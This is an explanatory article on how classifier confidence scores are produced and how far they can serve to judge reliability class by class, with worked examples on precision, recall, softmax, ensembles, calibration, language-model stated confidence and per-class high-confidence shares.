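# Using prediction confidence to assess a classifier's reliability, class by class

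## What a classifier reports and how it is judged

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes fixed in advance, such as emails into spam and not spam, or photographs into thirty species. Most classifiers give each label a score, usually between 0 and 1, and reports on them often include how many of these scores were high. Suppose a company uses a classifier to sort its post into routine letters and complaints. According to a report on the system, 90% of the letters labelled "routine" scored above 0.9, but only 25% of those labelled "complaint" did. The manager must decide whether the routine labels are safe to trust, whether the complaint labels are worthless, and whether staff should go back to sorting the post by hand.

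*Automated classification of Chandra X-ray point sources using machine learning methods* (2023) describes a classifier that sorts objects detected by the Chandra space telescope into eight classes. It labelled 114,642 objects as active galactic nuclei, the bright centres of some galaxies, and 32,600 of these labels (28%) had a score above 0.997. It also labelled 23,142 objects as pulsars, fast-spinning remnants of dead stars, but only 63 of these labels (about 0.3%) had a score above 0.997. Whether this difference should worry an astronomer depends on where the score comes from and what the astronomer wants to know.

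### From an input to a label

Training a classifier starts with examples whose class people already know. For the Chandra classifier these were 7,703 objects, each described by 41 measured properties such as its brightness at different wavelengths. Training adjusts the model until its output fits these examples. The trained model then takes the same properties of a new object and returns one score for each class, eight in this case. (Different kinds of model compute the scores in very different ways.) The class with the highest score becomes the label, or predicted class, and that score is the classifier's confidence in the label. In symbols, if the scores for K classes are p₁, p₂, …, p_K, the predicted class is the k with the largest p_k, and the confidence is that largest value. The true class is the label the object should have. It isn't among the classifier's inputs, so somebody has to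 establish it by other means.

The highest score alone doesn't show how close the second-best class came. *Explainable machine learning classification of Chandra X-ray sources* (Kumaran, Mandal and Bhattacharyya, 2026), a follow-up to the Chandra work, lists the two highest scores for a sample of objects. One object was catalogued as a young stellar object with a score of 0.435, but it scored almost as high, 0.425, as an ordinary star. Another scored 0.515 as a low-mass X-ray binary (a dense remnant drawing matter from a small companion star) and only 0.163 for its next best class. Neither object's top score is high, but the label is a much clearer choice for the binary. *Prediction of catheter navigation difficulty during mechanical thrombectomy*, a clinical study, accepts a prediction as high-confidence only when the second-highest score is less than 60% of the highest.

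The meaning of a confidence value also depends on the number of classes. If K scores sum to 1, their average is 1/K, and the largest score, which is the confidence, cannot be lower than that. The minimum confidence is therefore 0.5 with two classes, 0.25 with the four species labels in *Assessing 3D tree model quality and species classification using imbalance indices* (2026), and 0.125 with the eight Chandra classes. A confidence of 0.5 means a tie when there are two classes, but with eight it can mean that one class is clearly favoured, as it does for the X-ray binary. This minimum does not apply when a model scores each class separately, because those scores need not sum to 1.

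Confidence is a number the model produces, but the terms used for it can make it look like a fact about the world. The 2023 Chandra paper called its cut-offs of 0.997 and 0.9999 "3σ" and "4σ", terms physicists use to grade the strength of a result. Kumaran and colleagues now caution that these are only cut-offs on a model's output, not formal significance levels, and that precision and recall are the better test of how reliable the labels are.

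### Counting right and wrong labels

Both measures come from the confusion matrix, a table that sets true classes against predicted classes. To fill it in, somebody has to find the true class of every item in a test set. Suppose the company's staff read 10,000 letters and compare their own verdicts with the classifier's labels:

| | Labelled complaint | Labelled routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
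| Truly a complaint | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Truly routine | 60 | 9,840 | 9,900 |
| Total | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 |

Precision is the fraction of the items given a label that truly belong to that class. For complaints it is 60 out of 120, or 50%. Recall is the fraction of the items truly in a class that received its label, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The usual formulas count true positives (TP, items of the class that got its label), false positives (FP, other items that got it) and false negatives (FN, items of the class that did not):

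precision = TP / (TP + FP)  recall = TP / (TP + FN)

The base rate of a class is the fraction of all items that truly belong to it. Comparing a label's precision with the base rate shows how much information the label adds. The "complaint" label is wrong half the time, but it still carries a good deal of information because it raises the chance that a letter is a complaint from the base rate of 1% to 50%. The routine label adds little despite its precision of 99.6%, since calling every letter routine without opening it would already be right 99% of the time.

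Accuracy is the fraction of all labels that are right. In the table it is (60 + 9,840) / 10,000, or 99%. A classifier that never predicts a complaint would also have 99% accuracy, because it would get all 9,900 routine letters right and only the 100 complaints wrong. The two classifiers have the same accuracy even though the first finds 60 complaints and the second finds none. This is called the accuracy paradox. Google uses the same 1% example in its teaching material and advises against relying on accuracy when the classes are very unequal in size.

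This failure also occurs in practice, even with classes that are not very rare. *The Accuracy Paradox* (2026) examines a model that decides, separately for each of six enzyme classes, whether a case belongs to it. About 15% of the cases belonged to the class EC6, but the model never predicted it. Its yes-or-no answers for EC6 were still right about 85% of the time. The model made the opposite error with EC2. About 80% of cases belonged to that class, and the model answered "yes" for all but one of the 14,096 test cases, which gave a recall of 100% and an accuracy of 80%.

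Averages over classes can also hide poor performance on a small class. The Chandra classifier had an overall precision and recall of 93%, with each class weighted by its size. Precision was 97% and recall 98% for active galactic nuclei, but only 42% and 44% for pulsars. Pulsars made up only about 1% of the examples, so their low scores barely affected the average.

Another weakness of precision is that it depends on the mix of items in the test set. Suppose the company's staff had tested the same classifier on 5,000 complaints and 5,000 routine letters. If it still caught 60% of complaints and mislabelled routine letters at the same low rate, it would label 3,000 complaints correctly and about 30 routine letters wrongly. Precision would be 99% instead of 50%, with no change in the classifier. Recall would stay at 60%, because it is calculated only from actual complaints.

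In *Performance analysis of extragalactic classifications in Gaia Data Release 4*, Jamal, Bailer-Jones and colleagues (2026) evaluate a classifier that sorts objects seen by the Gaia satellite into stars, galaxies and quasars (very bright, distant galactic centres). They call precision "purity" and recall "completeness". They put the base rate of quasars at 1 in 1,000 and that of galaxies at 1 in 5,000, but quasars make up nearly a quarter of their labelled collection. They therefore rescale the confusion matrix to the proportions expected in the sky, which changes precision but not recall. Without this correction, they write, a classifier looks better than it is. In the previous data release, the classifier had a recall of 92% for quasars and galaxies but a precision of only 22%, so almost four in five of those labels were wrong. Jamal and colleagues do not report scores for stars, because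 labelling every object a star would give that class a precision and recall close to 1.

### Three questions about one score

A confusion matrix requires true labels, which are slow and expensive to collect. The classifier gives a confidence with every prediction without extra work, so people naturally use it instead of labels to judge whether a particular prediction is right, whether the predictions for a class are right, and whether the model is fit for use. The manager with the 90% and the 25% is probably asking all three questions.

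Confidence is most useful for judging a single prediction. In *Ensemble and temporal feature-based framework for rainfall classification in Bangladesh*, 70.1% of all predictions were right, compared with 98.9% of the 36,130 predictions with confidence between 0.9 and 1.0 and 33.2% of those below 0.4. Anyone choosing which of these predictions to check by hand should start with the least confident. But it took true labels to establish this pattern, and it may not hold for another model. True labels are also needed to check calibration, which is whether predictions with a confidence of 0.9, for example, are right nine times in ten. Even where the pattern holds, some confident predictions will be wrong. *XClass* (2026) reports another classifier of X-ray sources in which 98.2% of predictions reach 0.9, but cautions that it "can be confidently wrong", particularly about low-mass X-ray binaries.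 *Efficient Waste Sorting for Circular Economy* (2026) treats any error in its most confident group, where one class scores at least 0.95 and every other class at most 0.05, as lost. That seems fair, since nobody has a reason to recheck a prediction with a high score.

Precision measures how often the predictions for a class are right. The report on the letters instead gives a high-confidence share, the fraction of a class's labels whose confidence reaches the cut-off. A share of 25% means that 30 of the 120 complaint labels scored above 0.9. By the staff's count, half of the 120 are right, but the share would be 25% even if all or none of them were. Low confidence across a whole class can still be a useful hint. *Uncertainty-Aware Crossmodal Fusion for Classification of Animal Behavior* (2026) plots confidence class by class for recordings of animals and suggests collecting more data for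 any class where it is consistently low. However, the plots cover only correct predictions, so they don't show how often the model is wrong.

Whether a classifier is good enough depends on the job as well as the model. If the manager wants a short pile in which to look for complaints, 120 letters containing 60 complaints is much better than 10,000 containing 100. If the company has a legal duty to answer every complaint, the classifier is not good enough, because it misses 40. The report doesn't show these misses. The classifier labelled them "routine", so they are counted in the class with the reassuring 90%, and any that scored above 0.9 helped to raise that figure.

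*Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) presents a model that recognises 31 classes, mostly mammals and birds, in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. On the test images, the mean confidence was above 0.95 for every class, including one with only 18 test examples. The paper takes this as evidence that the model has learned all 31 classes robustly, but confidence alone cannot support that conclusion. The paper itself states that confidence does not measure correctness, and it concedes that its test-set results give confidence in place of precision and recall. The test images also came from the same pool as the training images, so they cannot show how well the model will work at a new site or with a new camera. For such uses, the paper calls the model a starting point and advises users who depend on the smallest classes to validate it locally.

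A less confident model can be more accurate. *Spectral classification of OB-type stars using tree-based ensemble methods* (2026) compares several models on the same task. The most accurate model, which was right on 88.9% of the stars in one experiment, had a median confidence of about 0.75, while less accurate models had medians between 0.97 and 1.00. The study of trees with four species labels ran two models on the same unlabelled trees. The first gave a confidence of 0.9 or more to 14% of the trees and the second to 42%. Wherever the first model was that confident, the second was too and gave the same species. Because the trees were unlabelled, the threefold difference in these shares does not show which model is more accurate.

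## How different models produce confidence scores

Two models can give a tree the same species label with very different confidence because they compute their scores differently. A neural network converts a few raw numbers into fractions, a random forest counts votes, and a language model can write a percentage when prompted. A score of 0.9 therefore measures something different for each of them.

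### Neural networks and the softmax

Most neural networks used for classification end in a layer that computes one number per class, the logit, which can take any value. A higher logit favours the class. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, z₂, …, z_K into positive scores that sum to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose the company adds invoices as a third class of post, and for one letter the network computes logits of 3 for routine, 1 for complaint and 0 for invoice. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 23.80. Dividing each by the sum gives scores of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the network labels the letter "routine" with a confidence of 0.84.

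Doubling the logits to 6, 2 and 0 would raise the confidence to 0.98, and halving them would lower it to 0.63. The label stays the same in all three cases, since multiplying every logit by the same positive number never changes which one is largest. Training rewards high scores for the true class, so a network can go on reducing its training error by enlarging its logits after it already labels every training example correctly. Two networks with identical labels can therefore have very different shares of predictions above 0.9. (A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number chosen on labelled data.)

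Softmax also has no score for "none of these". If a job application arrives in the post, the network still divides a total of 1 among routine, complaint and invoice, and the confidence is high whenever one logit is well above the other two.

### Votes and averages

A random forest consists of many decision trees, often several hundred. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an item's measured properties until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf. The trees differ because each one learns from a random resample of the training examples and considers only a random selection of properties at each test. In the original method, each tree votes for one class, and a class's score is its fraction of the votes. If 310 of 500 trees vote for "complaint", its score is 0.62. Some software instead averages the class proportions in the leaves the item reaches, so a leaf with eight complaints and two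 routine letters from the training data contributes 0.8 to the average for "complaint".

A random forest's confidence score measures how far its trees agree. A score near 1 requires almost all of them to agree, and since the trees differ by design, a few often predict another class even on an easy item. Forests therefore tend to give fewer extreme scores than boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier trees' combined output and a softmax or similar function converts the final total into scores. A forest's scores usually reach a cut-off of 0.9 less often, but this doesn't make its labels less accurate.

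Averaging also works with neural networks. An ensemble consists of several networks that start training from different random values. Each computes its own softmax scores for an item, and the ensemble's score for a class is the mean over the M networks:

p̄_k = (p_k⁽¹⁾ + p_k⁽²⁾ + … + p_k⁽ᴹ⁾) / M

Dropout can produce a similar average from a single network. During training, it switches off a random selection of the network's internal units at every step. Software normally disables dropout for prediction, but a user can leave it on, run the same letter through the network 30 times and average the 30 slightly different results. This takes one round of training and 30 predictions per item, while an ensemble of five networks takes five rounds of training and five predictions per item.

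When an ensemble averages its members' predicted probabilities, its confidence is never higher than the members' average confidence, and it is lower whenever they disagree about the label. If one network gives "complaint" 0.9 and another gives "routine" 0.9, the two classes tie at 0.5. Switching from one network to an ensemble of similar ones therefore tends to lower mean confidence, even though ensembles are usually more accurate than their members.

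An average can also hide the reason for doubt. Three networks that each give "complaint" 0.7 have the same mean as three that give it 1.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The first set of scores suggests that the letter is ambiguous, while the second shows strong disagreement between the networks. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty that comes from ambiguity in the input (aleatoric) from uncertainty that comes from a model's lack of knowledge (epistemic). More training data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty, and disagreement within an ensemble is a common estimate of it. More example complaints may therefore help when the networks disagree, but may not help much when they all return 0.7, because the letters themselves may be unclear.

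### Margin, entropy and energy

The top score is only one way to summarise a set of scores. The margin is the gap between the two highest:

margin = p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎

Of the two Chandra objects described earlier, the young stellar object has a margin of 0.01 and the X-ray binary a margin of 0.35.

Entropy uses the scores of all the classes:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K)

The entropy of the class scores is 0 when one class receives the entire score and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes have equal scores. High entropy therefore means low confidence.

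The energy score works on the logits, before softmax:

E = −ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall level. Energy keeps it. Its usual purpose is to detect items unlike the training data, on the assumption that a network gives familiar items larger logits and therefore lower energy. The measures can disagree, as four letters with different logits show:

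| Logits (routine, complaint, invoice) | Confidence | Margin | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.52 | −3.17 |
| −2, −4, −5 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 1.83 |
| 3, 2.9, 0 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.79 | −3.67 |
| 3, 2.3, 2.3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.04 | −3.69 |

The first two letters have identical softmax scores, and only the energy score indicates that the second may be unfamiliar. The last two have almost the same confidence, but the third has a smaller margin because "complaint" scores so close to "routine", and the fourth has higher entropy because neither alternative can be ruled out. The margin is more useful for judging whether the label could easily have been different, and entropy is more useful when someone must prepare for every plausible class.

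With two classes, confidence, margin and entropy always rank items in the same order, so a person would check the same items first whichever measure they used. A random forest produces the class scores needed to compute margin and entropy, but not the logits needed for this kind of energy score.

### Language models as classifiers

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To use one as a classifier, a user writes a prompt that contains the item and the list of classes, and asks for the correct class. The model has no output layer with one score per class, so its confidence has to come from the probabilities of its tokens, a confidence score generated in its response, or the agreement among its answers to the same prompt.

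At each step, a language model uses softmax to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The token-probability method takes the probability of the token that names the label as the confidence. This needs no extra computation, because the model already calculates that probability. If a label has several tokens, their probabilities have to be combined. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the probability of a sequence as the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. They also describe a common adjustment for length, which takes the T-th root of the product for a label of T tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the product is 0.54 and the adjusted value is 0.73. Compared with a one-token label at 0.70, the longer label looks less certain by the product but more certain by the adjusted value. A class could therefore have a small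 share of high-confidence predictions simply because its name is long.

The main obstacle is access to token probabilities. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) report in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that the APIs of OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock do not return them. However, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) obtained them for GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. Availability may depend on the model and service, so users have to check both.

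Stated confidence needs no such access. The user prompts the model for a label and a confidence, usually from 0 to 100, and reads the number from the reply. In a variant, the user requests the two most likely labels with a confidence for each, and keeps the first. The extra text makes each prediction somewhat more expensive.

Sampled confidence requires only repeated calls to the model. The user runs the same prompt several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and takes the fraction of replies that give the most common label. With four replies and two classes, the only possible values are 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In another variant, the user asks the model to state its confidence each time and averages the numbers.

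### How coarse the stated numbers are

Merdjanovska and colleagues compared these methods on four datasets. SST-2 has 872 movie reviews labeled positive or negative, and SST-5 has 2,210 labeled with five grades of sentiment. The other two are 6,000 question titles from Yahoo! Answers, labeled with ten topics, and 8,604 pairs of Amazon searches and products, labeled with four grades of relevance. The researchers tested Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both since surpassed by newer models, and could read token probabilities only from Qwen3-32B.

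On SST-2, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence scores: every multiple of 0.05 from 0.6 to 0.95 except 0.8, plus 0.98. More than half of its scores were exactly 0.95. It used at most 12 different scores on any of the four datasets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores were also concentrated, with 96% of them among its five most common values. Letting the models reason before answering made little difference, and using a scale from 0 to 9 concentrated the scores even more.

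A user who wants to reject doubtful predictions then has few cut-offs to choose from. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of Qwen's SST-2 labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. Reaching 98% meant using the next available cut-off, which rejected 39.7% of the labels and left the rest 98.7% accurate.

Merdjanovska and colleagues recover intermediate values from the probabilities of the digits. When a model writes "95", it has also given some probability to other digits in each position. Their method replaces each written digit with its average over all ten possibilities, weighted by probability:

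confidence in % = Σ 10d · P(xᵢ = d) + Σ d · P(xᵢ₊₁ = d), with both sums over d = 0, 1, …, 9

Here xᵢ is the tens digit and xᵢ₊₁ is the units digit. Suppose the model assigns the tens digit probabilities of 0.8 for 9 and 0.2 for 8, and the units digit probabilities of 0.9 for 5 and 0.1 for 0. The first sum is 72 + 16 = 88 and the second is 4.5, so the written 95 becomes 92.5. The formula is an approximation because the units digit's probabilities depend on the tens digit, and the interface returns them only for the tens digit the model wrote. The tens digit largely determines the result, so the error should usually be small.

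Digit weighting produced at least 630 different values on every dataset. On SST-2, it reached 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of predictions, which keeps about 100 of the 872 reviews from being rejected. However, it requires token probabilities, so users cannot use it if their provider withholds them.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B, averaged over the four datasets. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. ECE, the expected calibration error, measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. AUARC is the average accuracy of the remaining predictions as the user rejects more and more of the least confident ones.

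| Method | AUROC | ECE | AUARC, stepwise | AUARC, linear | Share on five commonest values | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.482 | 0.223 | 0.652 | – | 0% | 1.0 |
| Token probability | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.713 | 0.758 | 92% | 1.7 |
| Stated, with two guesses | 0.689 | 0.202 | 0.731 | 0.757 | 93% | 2.3 |
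| Agreement of four samples | 0.573 | 0.296 | 0.683 | 0.808 | 100% | 4.0 |
| Mean stated confidence, four samples | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.734 | 0.741 | 45% | 6.8 |
| Digit weighting | 0.670 | 0.234 | 0.736 | – | 1% | 1.7 |

The two AUARC columns differ in how they treat the gaps between available cut-offs. Linear interpolation draws a straight line between two points, so it includes accuracies that no actual cut-off can achieve. Stepwise interpolation, which Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend, includes only achievable accuracies. Agreement among four samples ranks first with linear interpolation but last with stepwise, so a published ranking of confidence methods can depend on which interpolation was used.

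Digit weighting has the highest stepwise AUARC, but it beats averaging four stated values by only 0.002. Its main advantage is that it needs a quarter of the compute. Asking for two guesses gives better AUROC and ECE. None of the methods separates right predictions from wrong ones well. Even at the best AUROC, a wrong prediction outranks a right one about three times in ten. Digit weighting makes the scores much finer but barely changes ECE.

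When a model uses only a few distinct scores, the share of predictions counted as high-confidence depends heavily on the cut-off. On SST-2, rejecting 39.7% of predictions left 60.3%, and more than half of all predictions scored exactly 0.95. The only higher score was 0.98, which at most about 10% of predictions could have received. A cut-off of 0.95 therefore counts more than half of the predictions as high-confidence, while 0.96 counts about a tenth or less. Raising the cut-off from 0.96 to 0.98 changes nothing. If the manager's letter classifier were a language model that usually stated 0.95 for routine letters and 0.9 for complaints, the large difference between the classes in the report could come from the gap between two neighbouring scores. Counting only scores "above 0.9" rather than "at least 0.9" could exclude most of the complaints.

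### What stated confidence tracks

A finer scale would not settle what the stated number measures. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether it reflects the chance that an answer is right or the model's readiness to stand by it. (This is Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind, not the astronomer of the Chandra work.) Each model first answered a question. In a separate call, it saw its answer again and rated how likely it was to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Later it had to either give the answer to a fictitious user or withhold it. The rating prompt did not mention this choice.

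Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered without writing out their reasoning. They also gave ratings from 0 to 100. The questions came from SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge that Kumaran converted to multiple choice with four options, and MMLU-Pro, which has ten options and harder problems. For comparison, the study computed a token probability from a softmax over the options. These probabilities were far too high, and the logits had to be divided by 3.4 to 7.8 to match them to accuracy. Dividing by even 3.4 would cut the letter's confidence from 0.84 to 0.51.

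Token probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the ten-step ratings and about 0.50 to 0.68 for the ratings from 0 to 100. Stated confidence was much better at predicting whether the model would later give or withhold its answer than whether the answer was correct. For Qwen 3 on SimpleQA, the rating from 0 to 100 had an AUROC of 0.63 for correctness and 0.88 for the decision, while token probability had 0.73 and 0.67. Across all combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating scale, the AUROC of stated confidence was on average 0.16 higher for the decision than for correctness. For token probability, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero.

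Gemma 4 was an extreme case. On MMLU-Pro, it gave a confidence score of 100 for 292 of the 296 questions on which it produced a usable number, but only 60% of its answers to those questions were right. With a cut-off of 0.9, about 99% of its answers would count as high-confidence.

The gap between 0.63 and 0.88 is inconclusive by itself. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 70, the rating predicts the decision perfectly, even if it is only an imperfect estimate of correctness. Kumaran addressed this by removing from the ten-step ratings the part that token probability could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision in all eight combinations of model and dataset, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, no better than guessing. This supports the view that stated confidence contains something besides evidence about the answer. The argument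 assumes that token probability captures most of that evidence, which is reasonable for models that answer directly.

Using token probability as the confidence score is less reasonable for models that reason first. The reasoning has often settled the choice before the model writes its answer, so the answer token has a probability close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. Kumaran also tested Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode, and added two harder sets of questions. Stated confidence again predicted the decision better than correctness, in 15 of 16 combinations. But it also separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did in four of the seven combinations where both were available. For Qwen 3 on MMLU-Pro, the AUROC was 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.54 for token probability. Stated confidence may therefore be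 the better choice for reasoning models, despite its faults.

Two related studies suggest that a model's stated confidence reflects some internal assessment of its answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found in four models that stated confidence and token probability each helped to predict whether the model would withhold an answer, even after accounting for the other. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activity just after the answer explained 38%. When the researchers transplanted this activity from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence, the rating fell. The model seems to form its assessment before any prompt asks for one. This is compatible with the later finding about commitment,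 since an assessment can guide behaviour and still be a poor measure of accuracy.

Stated confidence may be even less informative in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), which works with the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, describes stated confidence as systematically uninformative. It reports that the entropy of the logits from a single pass separates right from wrong answers substantially better.

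Most of these experiments used questions whose options change each time, so they cannot show whether stated confidence works equally well for every class. Wang and Li (2026) provide some evidence in *Beyond Hard Labels*, where they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for a probability for every class and compared the results with human judgments. One dataset contained 3,575 news sentences, each labelled by five people as factual, the writer's opinion or mixed. When a model called a sentence factual or opinion, a higher stated probability generally meant that more people had chosen the same class. Wang and Li found no comparable trend for sentences that a model called mixed, so raising the cut-off for that class would discard labels without making the rest agree better with people.

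## The share of high-confidence predictions in each class

The report on the company's letters gives one percentage for each label, 90% for "routine" and 25% for "complaint". Several other percentages use the same scores and look much the same on a page, so the measure needs an exact definition. For a class k and a cut-off t, the high-confidence share is

S_k(t) = (items labelled k with confidence of at least t) / (items labelled k)

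Both counts come straight from the classifier's output, so a wrong label counts exactly as much as a right one.

### Measures that resemble the share

The company's staff have read all 10,000 letters, so they can calculate the similar measures too. Suppose that 24 of the 30 "complaint" labels with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right, and that 32 of the 40 complaints the classifier mislabelled "routine" also had a confidence of at least 0.9.

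| Measure for complaints, cut-off 0.9 | Calculation | Result | Needs true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence share, S_k(0.9) | 30 of 120 letters labelled "complaint" | 25% | no |
| High confidence in any label, among true complaints | 56 of 100 true complaints | 56% | yes |
| High confidence in the right label, among true complaints | 24 of 100 true complaints | 24% | yes |
| Precision above the cut-off | 24 of 30 high-confidence "complaint" labels | 80% | yes |
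| Part of all high-confidence predictions | 30 of 8,922 high-confidence labels | 0.3% | no |

The 56% figure is the easiest to misread because more than half of it comes from complaints that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence. Mislabeling more complaints this way would raise the figure. The 0.3% figure is low mainly because the classifier rarely uses the complaint label. Even if all 120 complaint predictions had a confidence of at least 0.9, they would make up only 1.3% of the high-confidence predictions.

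Precision above the cut-off, here 80%, is probably what most readers have in mind when they see the 25%. (Whether confidence can stand in for precision depends on calibration, the subject of the next section.)

Mean confidence is another common substitute, and it can rank classes in the opposite order. If every label in a class has a confidence of 0.89, the mean is 0.89 and the share at a threshold of 0.9 is zero. If half the labels in another class have a confidence of 0.99 and the other half 0.55, the mean is 0.77, but the share is 50%.

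### An example with 1,000 items

Suppose a classifier labels 900 items "common" and 100 items "rare". Its confidence is at least 0.9 for 810 of the common labels (90%) and 25 of the rare labels (25%). The overall high-confidence share is 835 of 1,000, or 83.5%, and a report without a breakdown by class would give only this figure.

The overall share is an average of the class shares, weighted by how many items received each label:

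S(t) = Σ (n_k / N) · S_k(t) = 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.835

Here n_k is the number of items labelled k and N is the total number of items. The rare label has a weight of only 0.1, so its share of high-confidence predictions has little effect on the overall share. If no items with the rare label reached a confidence of 0.9, the overall share would be 81%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. A reader who saw the overall share fall from 83.5% one month to 81% the next would be unlikely to suspect that one of the two classes had lost all its high-confidence predictions.

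The overall share can also change when neither class share does. If the classifier gave 700 of the next 1,000 items the common label and 300 the rare one, and the class shares stayed at 90% and 25%, the overall share would fall to 70.5%. Someone watching only the overall share might conclude that the classifier had become less confident, when it had only used the rare label more often.

### How the cut-off changes the picture

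The two class shares also depend on the choice of 0.9. The table adds two other cut-offs, with invented but plausible counts:

| Confidence of at least | Common labels (900) | Rare labels (100) | All labels (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 873 (97%) | 85 (85%) | 95.8% |
| 0.9 | 810 (90%) | 25 (25%) | 83.5% |
| 0.95 | 720 (80%) | 5 (5%) | 72.5% |

The rare class looks almost as good as the common one at a cut-off of 0.7, where 85% of its labels count as high-confidence, but very poor at 0.95, where only 5% do. The share falls so much because 60 of the 100 rare labels have a confidence between 0.7 and 0.9, so they count at the lowest cut-off but not at the other two. Both percentages are accurate, so a person could quote whichever one supports their case for keeping or replacing the classifier.

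A second classifier might also have a share of 25% at 0.9, but with 25 of its 100 rare labels above 0.95 in confidence and the other 75 below 0.7. Its share would then be 25% at all three cut-offs. Most of the first classifier's rare labels are only mildly uncertain, whereas the second scores one group of items very high and barely separates a larger group from the common class. It would be worth checking what those 75 items have in common. They might come from a different source or belong to a subtype missing from the training data.

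It is therefore better to report each class's whole distribution, as a histogram or as a curve of S_k(t) for t from 0 to 1. The area under the curve equals the class's mean confidence. A label with a confidence of 0.8 counts towards the share at every cut-off from 0 to 0.8 and at none above, so it adds a strip 0.8 wide under the curve, and the average width of these strips is the mean confidence.

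Even a full distribution of confidence scores can mislead if it leaves out incorrect predictions. *Uncertainty-Aware Crossmodal Fusion for Classification of Animal Behavior* plots confidence only for correct predictions. It takes a high median with little spread to mean that the model recognises a class consistently, and a wide spread to mean that it does so less consistently. Among dog barks, the model was more confident about aggression than about contact or play, but its recall was lowest for aggression, at 64%, compared with 80% for contact and 75% for play. The test set had 160 recordings of two dogs, so the plot for aggression probably rests on about 15 correct predictions.

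If a report has room for only a few cut-offs, they should depend on how people will use the scores. If the company has every label scored below 0.9 rechecked by hand, then 0.9 is the right cut-off, and the counts show the workload, which is 90 common labels and 75 rare ones, or 165 of every 1,000 items. Without such a rule, 0.9 is an arbitrary choice, so it helps to fix the cut-off before looking at the results and to give counts as well as percentages, since 1 of 4 and 250 of 1,000 are both 25%.

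### Confidence measures for species maps

*Confidence and consistency in discrimination* (Somodi, Bede-Fazekas and colleagues, 2024) develops a related measure more formally, as part of a family of measures for ecological models that predict where a species can live. These models take properties of a location, such as its climate, and return a probability that the species occurs there. Field records of presences and absences supply the true classes.

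Somodi and colleagues criticize the usual ways of evaluating these models for giving correct predictions of absence as much weight as correct predictions of presence. They also object to counting a predicted presence as an error when nobody has observed the species there, since finding such places is a major reason for building the model. Their measures therefore use only locations where people have observed the species.

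The calculation begins with two thresholds. The lower one, T₁, is the mean predicted probability at all observed absences, and the upper one, T₂, is the mean at all observed presences. A prediction above T₂ counts as a certain presence, one at or below T₁ as a certain absence, and anything between them as uncertain. (The software also has an option that derives the thresholds from the base rate of the species instead.) Among the observed presences, let TP be the number of certain presences, UP the number of uncertain predictions and FN the number of certain absences, which are confident misses. The measures are

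CPP = TP / (TP + UP)  CP = (TP + FN) / (TP + UP + FN)

CPP stands for confidence in positive predictions and CP for confidence in predictions. The formulas follow the code of the function *Confidence of the predictive distribution model* in the R package confcons, which implements the measures. CPP excludes missed presences, but they raise CP, just as the confidently missed complaints raised the 56% above.

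For example, one of the package's own tests, *test confidence*, sets the thresholds at 0.4 and 0.6 and has three observed presences with predictions of 0.4, 0.6 and 1. The first is a miss, the second is uncertain and the third is a certain presence, so CPP is 1/2 and CP is 2/3. If another model raised the first prediction to 0.5 and changed nothing else, that location would become uncertain under the same thresholds. Both CPP and CP would then fall to 1/3, even though the new model's predictions were better.

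CPP differs from S_k(t) in several ways:

- Its denominator consists of observed presences, so it needs true labels. S_k(t) divides by the number of items labelled k, right or wrong.
- A confident prediction of presence at an observed absence would raise S_k(t) for the "present" label. It affects CPP only by shifting the lower threshold.
- CPP can include locations that a classifier would label "absent". With a lower threshold of 0.13, a presence with a predicted probability of 0.2 counts as uncertain, although most users would read 0.2 as a prediction of absence.
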